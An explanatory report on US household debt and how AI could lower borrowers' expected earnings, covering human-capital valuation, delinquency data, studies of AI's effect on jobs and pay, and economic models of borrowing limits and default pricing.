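# Household credit when AI lowers the value of human capital

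## How does lending to households rest on future earnings?

Household credit is money people borrow for their own use, including mortgages, student loans, car loans and credit card balances. Americans owed $19.1 trillion of it at the end of September 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby 2026). They repay most of it out of wages, so a bank that issues a thirty-year mortgage is relying on the borrower's pay for decades.

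Lending against future earnings is usually sound when a lender makes many loans. People lose jobs, fall ill and divorce at different times and for different reasons, so a lender with a million loans can estimate its average losses and set prices to cover them. A recession makes those estimates less reliable for a while. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a less familiar risk, because it could permanently lower the market value of particular skills for many borrowers within the same few years. Economists call a fall in earnings that hits many borrowers together a correlated shock. How much such a shock would hurt lenders depends on how their loans rely on earnings. That reliance is indirect, because earning power is an asset that no lender can seize.

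### Earning power as an asset

Human capital is the present value of what a person can expect to earn from work. Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker made the term standard in economics in the early 1960s. "Present value" means what a future sum is worth today. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 due in a year is worth $100 now, and money due in twenty years is worth a good deal less than its face. For someone who will earn y dollars at the end of each of the next T years, with a discount rate of r, the sum is

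y/(1+r) + y/(1+r)² + … + y/(1+r)^T

which is a geometric series and collapses to

PV = y × (1 − (1+r)^−T) / r

An example household earns $120,000 a year and has 25 working years left. It has just taken out a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage at 6.5% on a $500,000 home, with payments of about $2,528 a month, and it owes $8,000 on credit cards. These numbers are round but not far from what borrowers faced in 2026. The average 30-year mortgage rate rose from 6.43% in early July to 6.66% in late August and had passed 7% by November, according to *Map shows states where foreclosures are rising fastest* (Carbonaro, 2026). The average card balance was $6,678 per borrower, according to figures from the credit bureau TransUnion cited in *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026).

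At a 5% discount rate, (1.05)^−25 is about 0.295, so the fraction in the formula is 0.705/0.05, or about 14.09. Multiplying it by $120,000 gives the household's human capital, about $1.69 million, which doesn't appear on its financial statements. The household also has $100,000 in home equity, the value of the home minus the mortgage balance. People usually think of home equity as their savings, but this household's human capital is about seventeen times as large.

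If pay falls permanently by 30%, to $84,000, human capital drops by roughly $507,000, to about $1.18 million. That loss is five times the home equity. A year out of work followed by a return to the old salary would cost one year's pay, about $114,000 in present value. The household would have to go nearly five years without pay to lose as much as it would from the permanent cut.

The pay cut destroys more wealth than the year out of work, but it leaves the household with more cash. During the year out of work, the household has no wages to cover $30,000 of mortgage payments, while after the pay cut it still earns $84,000. Much of the debate about when people default is over whether lost wealth or a shortage of cash matters more.

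The formula is crude because it treats pay as flat and certain, and its result depends heavily on the discount rate, falling from about $2.09 million at 3% to about $1.28 million at 8%. The 30% cut removes the same share at any rate, and even at 8% the loss is nearly four times the home equity. A worker whose future pay has become less certain ought to discount it more heavily, so the value of human capital can fall before any employer changes a salary.

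Ordinary accounts show none of this. The household's conventional net worth (the home minus the mortgage and credit card debt) is $92,000 both the day before the pay cut and the day after.

### Why a lender cannot take it

A house is good collateral because it remains useful to a new owner, but earning power cannot be transferred to someone else. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and in 1867 Congress outlawed peonage, or forced labor to pay off a debt. Borrowers may promise a lender a share of future pay, but they remain free to quit, retire early, cut their hours or take a job that pays less, and no court will order them back to work. People willing to sell 25 years of salary would also have trouble finding a buyer, because the buyer would depend on their effort long after paying. Bankruptcy further weakens the lender's claim, since a court can cancel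 most card debt under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code and leave the debtor's later wages alone. Formal models of how much people can borrow start from this gap between what a household is worth and what it can pledge.

Before a mortgage closes, the lender checks pay slips, tax returns and bank statements for evidence of the borrower's earnings. Since 2014, federal rules under the Dodd–Frank Act have required the lender to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can repay. Card issuers have a lighter duty to consider whether an applicant can make the minimum payments, and they may generally rely on the income the applicant reports.

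After a default, a creditor who wins in court can usually garnish the debtor's wages, meaning the employer must withhold part of them to repay the debt. For ordinary consumer debts, federal law caps garnishment at 25% of disposable earnings, which are pay after taxes and other compulsory deductions. A few states, including Texas, bar it for most such debts. If the example household takes home $90,000, the cap is $22,500 a year. That amount falls as pay falls, and a creditor can garnish nothing from a person with no wage.

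Borrowers also repay to protect their credit records, since a good score makes the next loan cheaper. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) describes one common summary of these records, the Equifax Risk Score, as a prediction of how likely a consumer is to fall 90 or more days behind. The score runs from 280 to 850, and the Federal Reserve's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households* counts borrowers above 719 as prime and those below 620 as subprime. The incentive to protect a score probably weakens for someone who no longer expects to qualify for a loan at all.

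Garnishment and credit records work best on borrowers who can pay but would rather not, and they recover little from borrowers who have lost their earnings.

### How lenders measure the risk

The debt-service ratio is required loan payments divided by income. Suppose the minimum payment on the household's cards is $200 a month. Its required payments then total $2,728 against monthly pay of $10,000, a ratio of 27%. The 30% pay cut raises the ratio to 39%, even though the household has borrowed nothing more. Lenders generally use pay before tax, but the Federal Reserve uses disposable income. With take-home pay of $7,500 a month, the household's ratio by that measure would be 36% before the pay cut. The household will still owe about $129,000 on its mortgage when its 25 working years end.

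The loan-to-value ratio is the mortgage balance divided by the value of the home, here 80%. If the home lost a fifth of its value, the ratio would reach 100%. Any further fall would leave the owner with negative equity, meaning that selling the home would not raise enough to repay the mortgage.

A loan is delinquent when its payments are late. The New York Fed counts delinquency from 30 days late and calls a loan seriously delinquent at 90. A loan is in default when the lender treats it as failed, often also at 90 days. The probability of default (PD) is the share of loans that a lender expects to default within a year, based on the record of similar loans. The closest public substitute is the share of balances that become seriously delinquent over a year, which the New York Fed put at 1.52% for mortgages and 6.97% for credit cards in the year to June 2026. Both figures average over good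 and bad borrowers, so they are probably too high for a household with a clean record.

Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the balance that the lender doesn't recover. Suppose the household defaults, and the lender forecloses and sells the home for $425,000, 15% below its value. Legal fees, upkeep and missed interest take $45,000 of that, so the lender recovers $380,000 of the $400,000 balance and LGD is 5%. The cards have no collateral. If collectors recover 15 cents on the dollar, LGD is 85%.

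On these assumptions, the expected loss for a year (PD × LGD × balance) is about $300 on the $400,000 mortgage and about $470 on the $8,000 card balance. The larger expected loss on a much smaller balance helps explain why card interest rates are higher than mortgage rates.

The mortgage looks safe in that calculation because of the house, which is worth $500,000 only while other people can afford to buy it at that price. If local prices fall 20% before the foreclosure, the home sells for $340,000, the lender recovers $295,000, and LGD rises from 5% to 26%. A correlated shock can raise both PD, through lower pay, and LGD, through forced sales and weaker demand. The loss then falls on a bank, an insurer, an investor or the taxpayer, depending on who holds or guarantees the loan.

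### What American households owe

The New York Fed estimates household debt from a sample of Equifax credit reports. The balances below are for the end of September 2026, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The share of each type of debt that was 90 or more days late is for the end of June, from the National Association of Home Builders' *Serious Delinquencies Edge Lower While Mortgage Transitions Rise* (2026). The last column shows the New York Fed's estimate of the flow into serious delinquency over the year to June.

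| Type of debt | Balance ($ billion) | Share of total | 90+ days late | Became 90+ days late within the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 13,374 | 70% | 0.99% | 1.52% |
| Home equity lines of credit | 481 | 3% | 0.99% | 1.15% |
| Car loans | 1,734 | 9% | 5.5% | 3.00% |
| Student loans | 1,656 | 9% | 10.6% | 7.83% |
| Credit cards | 1,285 | 7% | 12.9% | 6.97% |
| Other (store cards, personal loans) | about 575 | 3% | n/a | 5.19% |
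| Total | 19,105 | 100% | 3.3% | 2.57% |

A home equity line of credit lets an owner borrow against the home as needed, up to a limit. The table has two columns for lateness because the New York Fed's 90-day category includes debts that lenders have written off but still report to the credit bureau. Old defaults therefore accumulate in the credit card figure, and the flow of newly late loans is a better guide to how many are going bad now.

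In the third quarter, 5% of all balances were in some stage of delinquency, up 0.3 percentage points from the second. Derby describes that level as consistent with conditions before the pandemic and far below those of the financial crisis. Student loans got slightly worse, with 10.9% of balances more than 90 days late. Total balances grew by $334 billion in the quarter, but this overstates new borrowing. According to EconoTimes, about half of the $257 billion rise in mortgages was debt that had dropped out of credit reports during a transfer between servicers, the companies that collect payments, and then came back.

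The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body for lenders, put mortgage delinquency at 4.42% in the same quarter, but it counts loans, whereas the New York Fed counts dollars. Marina Walsh, who heads the association's industry analysis, observed that its rate closely tracks unemployment, which was then 4.1% (McBride, 2026, *MBA*). That is about as direct a sign as aggregate data can give that mortgage repayment depends on jobs. Serious delinquency on the loans of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, was 0.63% and 0.62% respectively in October 2026, compared with 5.59% and 4.20% in February 2010, after house prices had collapsed and unemployment had soared (McBride, 2026, *Fannie and Freddie*).

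The Federal Reserve reports that prime borrowers, who have good credit records, owe most household debt. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, finds that a large majority of recent mortgages went to borrowers with credit scores above 760. This is careful lending by the standards of the mid-2000s, but lenders rely largely on how borrowers have paid in the past and a single check of their earnings when they applied.

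Nobody routinely updates that check. A standard US mortgage application asks for the borrower's employer, job title and income, but after that the servicer mostly sees only whether the payments arrive. A bank that also holds the borrower's current account can see their salary come in, and a card issuer may ask about income again when a customer wants a higher limit, but lenders seldom track what the borrower does for a living. Credit bureaus don't supply this information either. The New York Fed's description of its Equifax data lists balances, limits, late payments, bankruptcies, age and address, but not income or occupation. Its researchers therefore had to sort cardholders by neighbourhood to compare richer and poorer ones. Bragg reports that 10.3% of card balances in the lowest-income areas became seriously delinquent over the past year, against 4.4% in the wealthiest.

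Neighbourhood is a passable proxy for income but a poor one for occupation, since an accountant, a nurse and a software developer can live on the same street with the same credit score and the same mortgage. A lender that wanted to know how much of its lending depends on accountants' pay would have to rely on the job titles on old application forms, some ten or twenty years out of date.

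## How far could AI lower what borrowers expect to earn?

By late 2026, AI had done little visible damage to the pay of people who already had jobs. The clearest change was that employers had hired fewer people in their early twenties for office work, and economists disagree about how much of that AI caused. This record is somewhat reassuring for lenders, because most mortgage borrowers are older and already employed. But it covers years of low unemployment, and much of it predates the strongest AI systems. Earlier waves of automation and mass layoffs give a better idea of how much of their earnings people could lose.

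### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they extended the 2005–2019 trend to about 33.4 million jobs and compared it with the actual count of about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

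A trend line cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes after 2019. The researchers point to higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it barely moved. That difference fits AI better than the other explanations.

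*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks at AI more directly by comparing occupations. First published in August 2025 and since extended to June 2026, it uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

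Older workers show no such gap. The number of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not quit or lose them more often than before. Base pay followed much the same path in exposed and unexposed jobs, although the ADP figure omits bonuses and shares, which make up a good part of pay in the best-paid exposed jobs.

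The people whose earnings prospects are worsening are mostly future borrowers. Graduates of AI-exposed majors are settling for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants, according to *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026), and students have begun to turn away from computing degrees.

It is unsettled how much of the 19% is due to AI. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which suggests that AI is a cause. For the youngest group, employment is about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, and the effect fades with age. Where workers mostly use AI as an aid, employment is flat or rising. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

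The case is weaker after accounting for education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an 18% gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but it shrinks to 9% once they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample of firms, it shrinks from 19% to 6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These results are hard to interpret because AI is good at the book knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for degrees may remove part of AI's own effect.

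The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2%, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13% in the ADP data. Summarizing the revised paper in *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The 19% figure may therefore not hold for the whole country. Still, the ADP data are not the only evidence. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found less hiring of young exposed workers in the US and Britain from 2022.

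In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) question whether the decline in exposed jobs began with ChatGPT's release. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. That risk is normally 20% to 80% lower for people in highly exposed work, such as computing, than for people in work such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the risk in exposed jobs levelled off afterward. The gap's narrowing tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. A regression without the interest rate shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappears when the rate is added. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, the graduating classes of 2021 onward also entered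 exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause everything that happened after November 2022, but weaker evidence that AI has done nothing. Interest rates rose just before AI tools spread and then stayed high, so one rate cycle is not enough to separate the two effects cleanly. Benefit claims also miss graduates who never found a first job, the group that worries Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Their estimate hardly changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much higher rates affected office work.

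Studies that follow individual workers tend to find that AI has no effect on earnings. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish administrative records and found precisely estimated zero effects on earnings and hours. Frank and colleagues describe a second round of the Danish data, in which chatbot use was near-universal in workplaces that supported it and there was still no effect on earnings. They also cite an American study with small positive effects on wages and no fall in job openings. These results make it unlikely that using a chatbot has hurt the typical user. They are weaker evidence on whether the market price of an occupation's work is falling, because users and non-users would both lose and a comparison between them would show no difference.

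Edlich and Slok (2026) do find lower pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people use the AI model Claude for their tasks. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in high-use occupations after 2023, and no effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so they appear to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been. The losses are largest for the lowest earners, and there is no significant effect for top earners. These results fit poorly with the ADP records, where base pay barely diverged, and the comparison could easily reflect other changes in low-wage pay after the pandemic.

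Company announcements are weak evidence, because some executives blame AI for cuts that have ordinary financial causes. All of these data also lag the technology. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI models can complete successfully half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, so a survey that ends in 2024 describes tools far weaker than those employers could buy in late 2026.

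### What a lost job costs

Displacement means losing a job because the work is no longer needed. If the example household, which earns $120,000 a year, goes six months without pay, it loses $60,000. It usually loses even more from lower pay in the next job, and the pay cut is often permanent.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security earnings records to compare men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who did not. The displaced men had worked for a larger employer for at least three years. Over the next twenty years, discounted at 5%, they lost 1.4 years of their old earnings if the national unemployment rate was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For the example household, that would be $168,000 or $336,000, against home equity of $100,000. At the same discount rate, twenty years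 of level pay is worth about 12.5 years' pay, so the men lost roughly 11% or 22% of the value of twenty years' earnings.

Workers whose whole local economy is shrinking may do worse. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) found lasting losses of about 25% a year among long-serving employees of distressed Pennsylvania firms in the early 1980s. Economists have disputed such estimates because a common method compares displaced workers with people who stayed in work throughout, an unusually lucky group. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Pawel Krolikowski, 2018) dropped the requirement that the comparison group stay in work, and the long-run loss in its data fell from 25% to 5%. The size of the permanent loss for an average displaced worker is therefore still in doubt, and a lender should treat the figures above as the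 high end of the evidence.

A worker whose skill has lost its market is probably worse off than the average person who loses a job. People who lose a job normally look for the same kind of work elsewhere, giving up seniority, knowledge specific to their old employer and perhaps an unusually generous salary. If the occupation itself has changed, they must learn its new requirements or leave it. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska measured these changes from the skills that employers listed in online job ads. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, mainly because workers without the new skills move to occupations that pay less.

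New technology can reduce the earnings of highly paid workers too. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller (2023) matched the text of patents to descriptions of job tasks to study the earnings of workers whose tasks resembled new inventions. Technologies that replace labour lowered earnings and raised the risk of job loss for all exposed workers. Technologies that make labour more productive raised employment and total wages in an occupation, but lowered the earnings of its existing older and highly paid workers. They explain this with human capital that is specific to a vintage of technology. An expert's high salary reflects years spent mastering the old method, and newcomers can learn a new one just as fast.

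A bank lends to particular people, and an occupation can grow and pay well on average while a 50-year-old in it with a mortgage earns less than before. So far the ADP records show nearly the opposite, with employment holding up among experienced workers but not among beginners. This may be because AI does not replace the judgement that comes with experience. Employers may also find it easier to stop hiring than to cut the pay of existing staff, in which case the effect on experienced workers will take longer to appear.

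### Why recessions speed up automation

Firms seem to do much of their automating in downturns. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that about 88% of American job losses in routine occupations since the mid-1980s came within a twelve-month window around a recession. One explanation is that reorganising an office around new software disrupts its work, and a firm loses less business from the disruption when it has fewer orders to fill. Managers who have to cut staff can also choose roles that software might cover, and they need not refill those roles when customers return.

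Job advertisements support this account. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers asked for more skills in the cities hit hardest by the 2007–2009 recession. Those higher requirements were still in place at the end of 2015, and the same cities and firms had invested more in equipment. Skill requirements rose most in routine office work.

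Outside the United States, the evidence is weaker. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that industries with more routine work or more robots did not recover their jobs more slowly. American employers can lay people off more easily than most, which may be why jobs in these industries recover more slowly there.

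There has not yet been a recession in the generative-AI years. Unemployment is still low, and a firm that is growing or steady can shrink a department by leaving vacancies unfilled. A firm whose revenue has just dropped 15% cannot wait for people to retire. In a recession, a fall in hiring that now mainly affects 23-year-olds could therefore turn into layoffs of 45-year-olds. On Davis and von Wachter's figures, losing a job then costs workers twice as much in earnings as it does when unemployment is low.

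### Three kinds of income risk

Labour-income risk is the chance that earnings turn out lower than expected, temporarily or permanently. Lenders care about how long the loss lasts, how many borrowers it affects, and whether those borrowers can find similar work.

| Source of the loss | How long it lasts | Who shares it | Can the worker move to similar work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bad luck, such as one employer closing | Often months, longer after many years in one job | Few of the lender's other borrowers | Yes, other employers still want the skill |
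| Recession | A few years for the economy, longer for many who lose jobs | Workers in many industries at once | Usually, once hiring recovers |
| Technology shock | Possibly the rest of a career | People with the same skill, whoever employs them | Often only after retraining or at lower pay |

A technology shock differs most from a recession in the last column, where forecasts are also least certain. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. All of them have some route into a growing occupation, but only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. Ramírez and colleagues also expect more than 70%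 of the declining employment to be in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs, chiefly office support, sales and transport. If they are right, the losses would fall less on prime mortgage borrowers than talk of white-collar automation suggests.

Real episodes mix these kinds of risk. The Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs during a recession, while their industry was also shrinking for other reasons. A lender that sees missed payments rise could mistake the start of a technology shock for an ordinary downturn and expect incomes to recover.

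### Three illustrations

The later sections use a common set of illustrative numbers, called Slow, Steady and Sharp, which are not forecasts. They cover only people in highly exposed occupations and don't estimate how many mortgage borrowers that includes. They also leave out anyone whose pay AI raises.

In the Slow scenario, nobody loses a job. Pay in exposed occupations falls behind its old path by one percentage point a year for ten years, then stays 10% below it. A worker who would otherwise have had real raises of 1% a year would earn about the same at the end of the decade as at the start. After two years the gap is 2%, which is much less than the 6.7% that Edlich and Slok report but more than any gap in the Danish records.

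In Steady, 2% of the original group of exposed workers are displaced each year for ten years, 20% in all, and they return to work at 30% lower pay. That rate of displacement would be hard to notice in the national figures, since American employers already lay off or dismiss around 1% of their staff every month. The difference is that these workers never return to their old pay. A permanent 30% cut is larger than the average loss in any of the studies above, so it fits people who have to leave their occupation but would overstate the loss for those who can stay.

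In Sharp, 15% are displaced within two years, on the same terms. As a rough precedent, employment in American manufacturing fell by about a sixth in the two years from December 2007, although some of those jobs disappeared through retirement or resignation. Others have described more extreme cases. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that Anthropic has outlined for the US job market, and its headline figure is the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years.

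The table applies each illustration to the example household and its $1.69 million of human capital. The calculations assume that pay would otherwise have stayed level and that displaced workers find new jobs immediately.

| | Slow | Steady | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exposed workers displaced after two years | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| Share displaced after ten years | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Average pay of the original group after two years | 2% lower | 1.2% lower | 4.5% lower |
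| Average pay after ten years | 10% lower | 6% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Debt-service ratio of an affected household (27% before) | 30% after ten years | 39% | 39% |
| Average loss of human capital per exposed household | $124,000 (7.3%) | $74,000 (4.4%) | $74,000 (4.3%) |

Slow reduces earning power the most on average, because it affects everyone and lasts until retirement. Steady and Sharp cost the average exposed household almost the same amount, but in Sharp, 85% of households lose nothing, while a household displaced at the outset loses about $507,000. Households can't know in advance whether they will be displaced. A household that took the Steady illustration seriously would have reason to consider itself $74,000 poorer today, even though its salary hasn't changed.

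The illustrations don't specify how long the job search lasts. A six-month search would add about $42,000 to the loss, half a year's pay at the new salary of $84,000, and would leave the household without wages for its loan payments during those months.

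## How much can people borrow against future earnings, and why would the limit fall?

Without collateral, a household can borrow only a small part of what it expects to earn. The example household's $1.69 million of human capital would support between $32,000 and $185,000 of unsecured debt, such as card balances and personal loans, depending on how much a default would harm it. Economists are less sure of the size of this limit than of the direction it would move. It falls when expected earnings fall, and it can fall further when those earnings become less certain. The amount the household wants to borrow can fall or rise, because workers who fear a pay cut tend to save, while workers who have just lost a job need cash.

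### A promise to keep working

Hart and Moore (1991), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, worked out how much an investor would lend to an entrepreneur who is free to quit. Suppose a project earns 10 a year as long as the entrepreneur runs it, and its equipment is worth nothing to anyone else. The entrepreneur can credibly promise to pay the investor 8 at the end of this year, because the investor could otherwise seize the whole 10. The entrepreneur can't credibly promise another 8 next year, because they can threaten to quit when that year begins. Since quitting would leave the investor with only useless equipment, the two would renegotiate and split next year's 10 equally, so the investor can count on only 5 from that year.

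The entrepreneur can threaten to quit at any time, which limits how much they can owe at every date and leaves some profitable projects unfunded. Equipment that the investor could sell raises the limit, and longer-lasting equipment supports a longer loan. Hart and Moore note that bankers already advise matching the length of a loan to the life of the assets behind it. This also fits household lending, where a house can back a thirty-year debt.

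Card borrowers have no equipment to lose, and they keep their earning power when they stop paying. By Hart and Moore's reasoning alone, nobody would lend to them. Card lending exists because defaulting hurts borrowers in other ways.

### The largest debt worth repaying

Lochner and Monge-Naranjo (2011), in *The Nature of Credit Constraints and Human Capital*, built a model of student borrowing around the costs of default. A borrower repays a private loan only if repaying costs less than defaulting, so lenders lend no more than the borrower would choose to repay. In the simplest version of the model, people who default lose a fixed share of their earnings. In a fuller version, they also cannot borrow for some years.

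If default costs a share k of annual earnings y for n years, and the interest rate is r, the present value of that cost is

L = k × y × (1 − (1+r)^−n) / r

A borrower who owes more than L loses less by defaulting than by repaying, so L is about the most a lender will lend. The fraction at the end is the same annuity factor that converts pay into human capital, but it covers the length of the penalty instead of a working life.

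If k is 10%, n is ten years and r is 5%, the annuity factor is 7.72 and the example household's limit is 0.10 × $120,000 × 7.72, or about $92,700. That is 5.5% of its human capital. After a 30% pay cut, the limit falls by $27,800 to about $64,900.

The limit can fall before pay does if lenders expect the pay cut. A lender who expected the Slow illustration to come true would reduce the household's limit by about 5% at the outset, to $87,900, while the household still earned its full salary.

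Nobody has a good measure of k. Lochner and Monge-Naranjo include garnishment, the cost of avoiding it by moving or working off the books, and the difficulty of finding a job or home with a bad credit record. They chose 20% of earnings for ten years because it produced realistic amounts of borrowing. In *A Quantitative Theory of Unsecured Consumer Credit with Risk of Default*, Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues (2007) fitted a model of the whole unsecured market to American data and got 3.5% of earnings for an average of ten years, on top of a ban on new borrowing. In the formula, the first estimate gives the household a limit of $185,300 and the second gives $32,400. If pay falls by 30% and k stays the same, both limits also fall by 30%.

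Lochner and Monge-Naranjo find that the threat of losing access to credit supports more lending when earnings rise steeply with experience, since people who expect raises have more reason to borrow. A worker whose raises have stopped therefore has less to lose by defaulting, and their borrowing limit could fall by more than their pay. On the other hand, a worker whose pay has become erratic may value a credit line more, to get through bad months, so the limit may not fall. It is unclear from the models which effect would be larger after a technology shock.

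Bankruptcy law also affects the limit. Livshits, MacGee and Tertilt (2006), in *Consumer Bankruptcy*, simulated one system resembling US Chapter 7 and another based on older European laws, under which debt is never forgiven and creditors take a share of the borrower's pay for as long as the borrower remains in bankruptcy. Simulated household debt was 8.4% of annual earnings under the American system and 14.8% under the European one, and the borrowing limit rose most for the young, who have the most earnings ahead of them. Stronger claims on future pay let people borrow more, but they also expose lenders to larger losses if that pay falls permanently.

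Some historical evidence suggests that lenders respond to expected earnings. Private student lending in the US grew from $1.3 billion in 1995–96 to almost $14 billion in 2004–05. Lochner and Monge-Naranjo argue that the rising value of a degree had increased the debt that students could credibly promise to repay. But tuition was also rising while the real value of federal loan limits was not, so students needed more money regardless of what lenders expected them to earn. If Lochner and Monge-Naranjo are right, a fall in the value of a degree should shrink private student credit.

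### How the chance of default sets the rate

Nobody defaults in Lochner and Monge-Naranjo's model, because lenders know what each borrower will earn. Some borrowers default once earnings are uncertain and payments are fixed. The lecture slides *Credit & Insurance for Human Capital Investments* contrast this with a loan whose repayments vary fully with earnings, on which no borrower would choose to default. Income-share agreements, in which students repay a percentage of their pay, come closer to such a loan, but a credit card balance doesn't adjust to the borrower's salary.

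Lenders charge for this risk. If they recover nothing from borrowers who default, then the rate R at which they break even satisfies

(1 + R)(1 − PD) = 1 + r

where r is now the rate on a loan that is certain to be repaid, which here also stands for the lender's cost of funds. Chatterjee and colleagues and Livshits and colleagues both use versions of this equation. With r at 5% and a PD of 7%, close to the recent figure for credit cards, R is 12.9%. Real card rates also have to cover running costs, which Livshits and colleagues put at about four percentage points.

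Borrowers have more reason to default on a larger debt, so the probability of default depends on the size of the loan. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, a small enough loan gets the safe interest rate because nobody would default on it. The rate then rises with the amount borrowed, and beyond some size no rate is high enough for lenders to break even. Each type of household therefore has its own credit limit, which comes from lenders' need to break even and not from a set rule.

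An example shows how the risk of a pay cut changes this limit. Suppose the household borrows for one year, and its pay may fall to $84,000 before the loan is due. With k at 10%, it will repay up to $92,700 if it keeps its salary and up to $64,900 if it does not. A lender can therefore count on being repaid $64,900, and at 5% interest would lend $61,800 today against that promise. If the household promises $92,700, it will default if its pay is cut.

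| Chance of the pay cut | Break-even rate on the $92,700 promise | Cash the promise raises today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $88,200 |
| 7% | 12.9% | $82,100 |
| 15% | 23.5% | $75,000 |
| 30% | 50% | $61,800 |

As the risk of a pay cut grows, lenders charge a higher interest rate and advance less cash for the same promised repayment. At a 30% chance of a cut, the larger loan would give the household no more cash than the safe loan, but the household would owe $27,800 more next year. Above 30%, it would provide less, so the market for the larger loan closes. The household can then borrow only as much as it could if the pay cut had already happened, even though it is still more likely than not to keep its salary.

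If collectors recover 15 cents of each dollar that defaulters owe, the break-even interest rate at a 15% probability of default falls only from 23.5% to 20.3%.

Whether a household defaults depends on how long a loss of pay lasts as well as on its size. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for a given kind of household and a given debt, default occurs only within a band of earnings. Households above the band can easily repay. Those below it also repay if they can still borrow enough to get by, because they want to keep their access to credit until their earnings recover. Workers whose skills are no longer in demand have no recovery to wait for, so this reason to repay is much weaker for them.

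The models explain how lenders price default better than they explain why people default. In Livshits and colleagues' simulation, 92% of bankruptcies followed an unexpected expense, such as a medical bill or a divorce. But in a survey of bankrupt Americans that they cite, 67.5% named job loss as a main cause. The simulation's pay shocks are also based on estimates of how much individual earnings ordinarily vary, so we can learn little from its results about years in which an occupation loses a large part of its pay.

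### What households want to borrow

People borrow partly because they expect to earn more later. *Credit Constraints in Education* (Lochner and Monge-Naranjo, 2012), a review of the research, gives two reasons why students borrow more when their earnings prospects improve. Education becomes a better investment, and students want to spend some of their higher future income now. For the same reasons, they borrow less when their prospects worsen.

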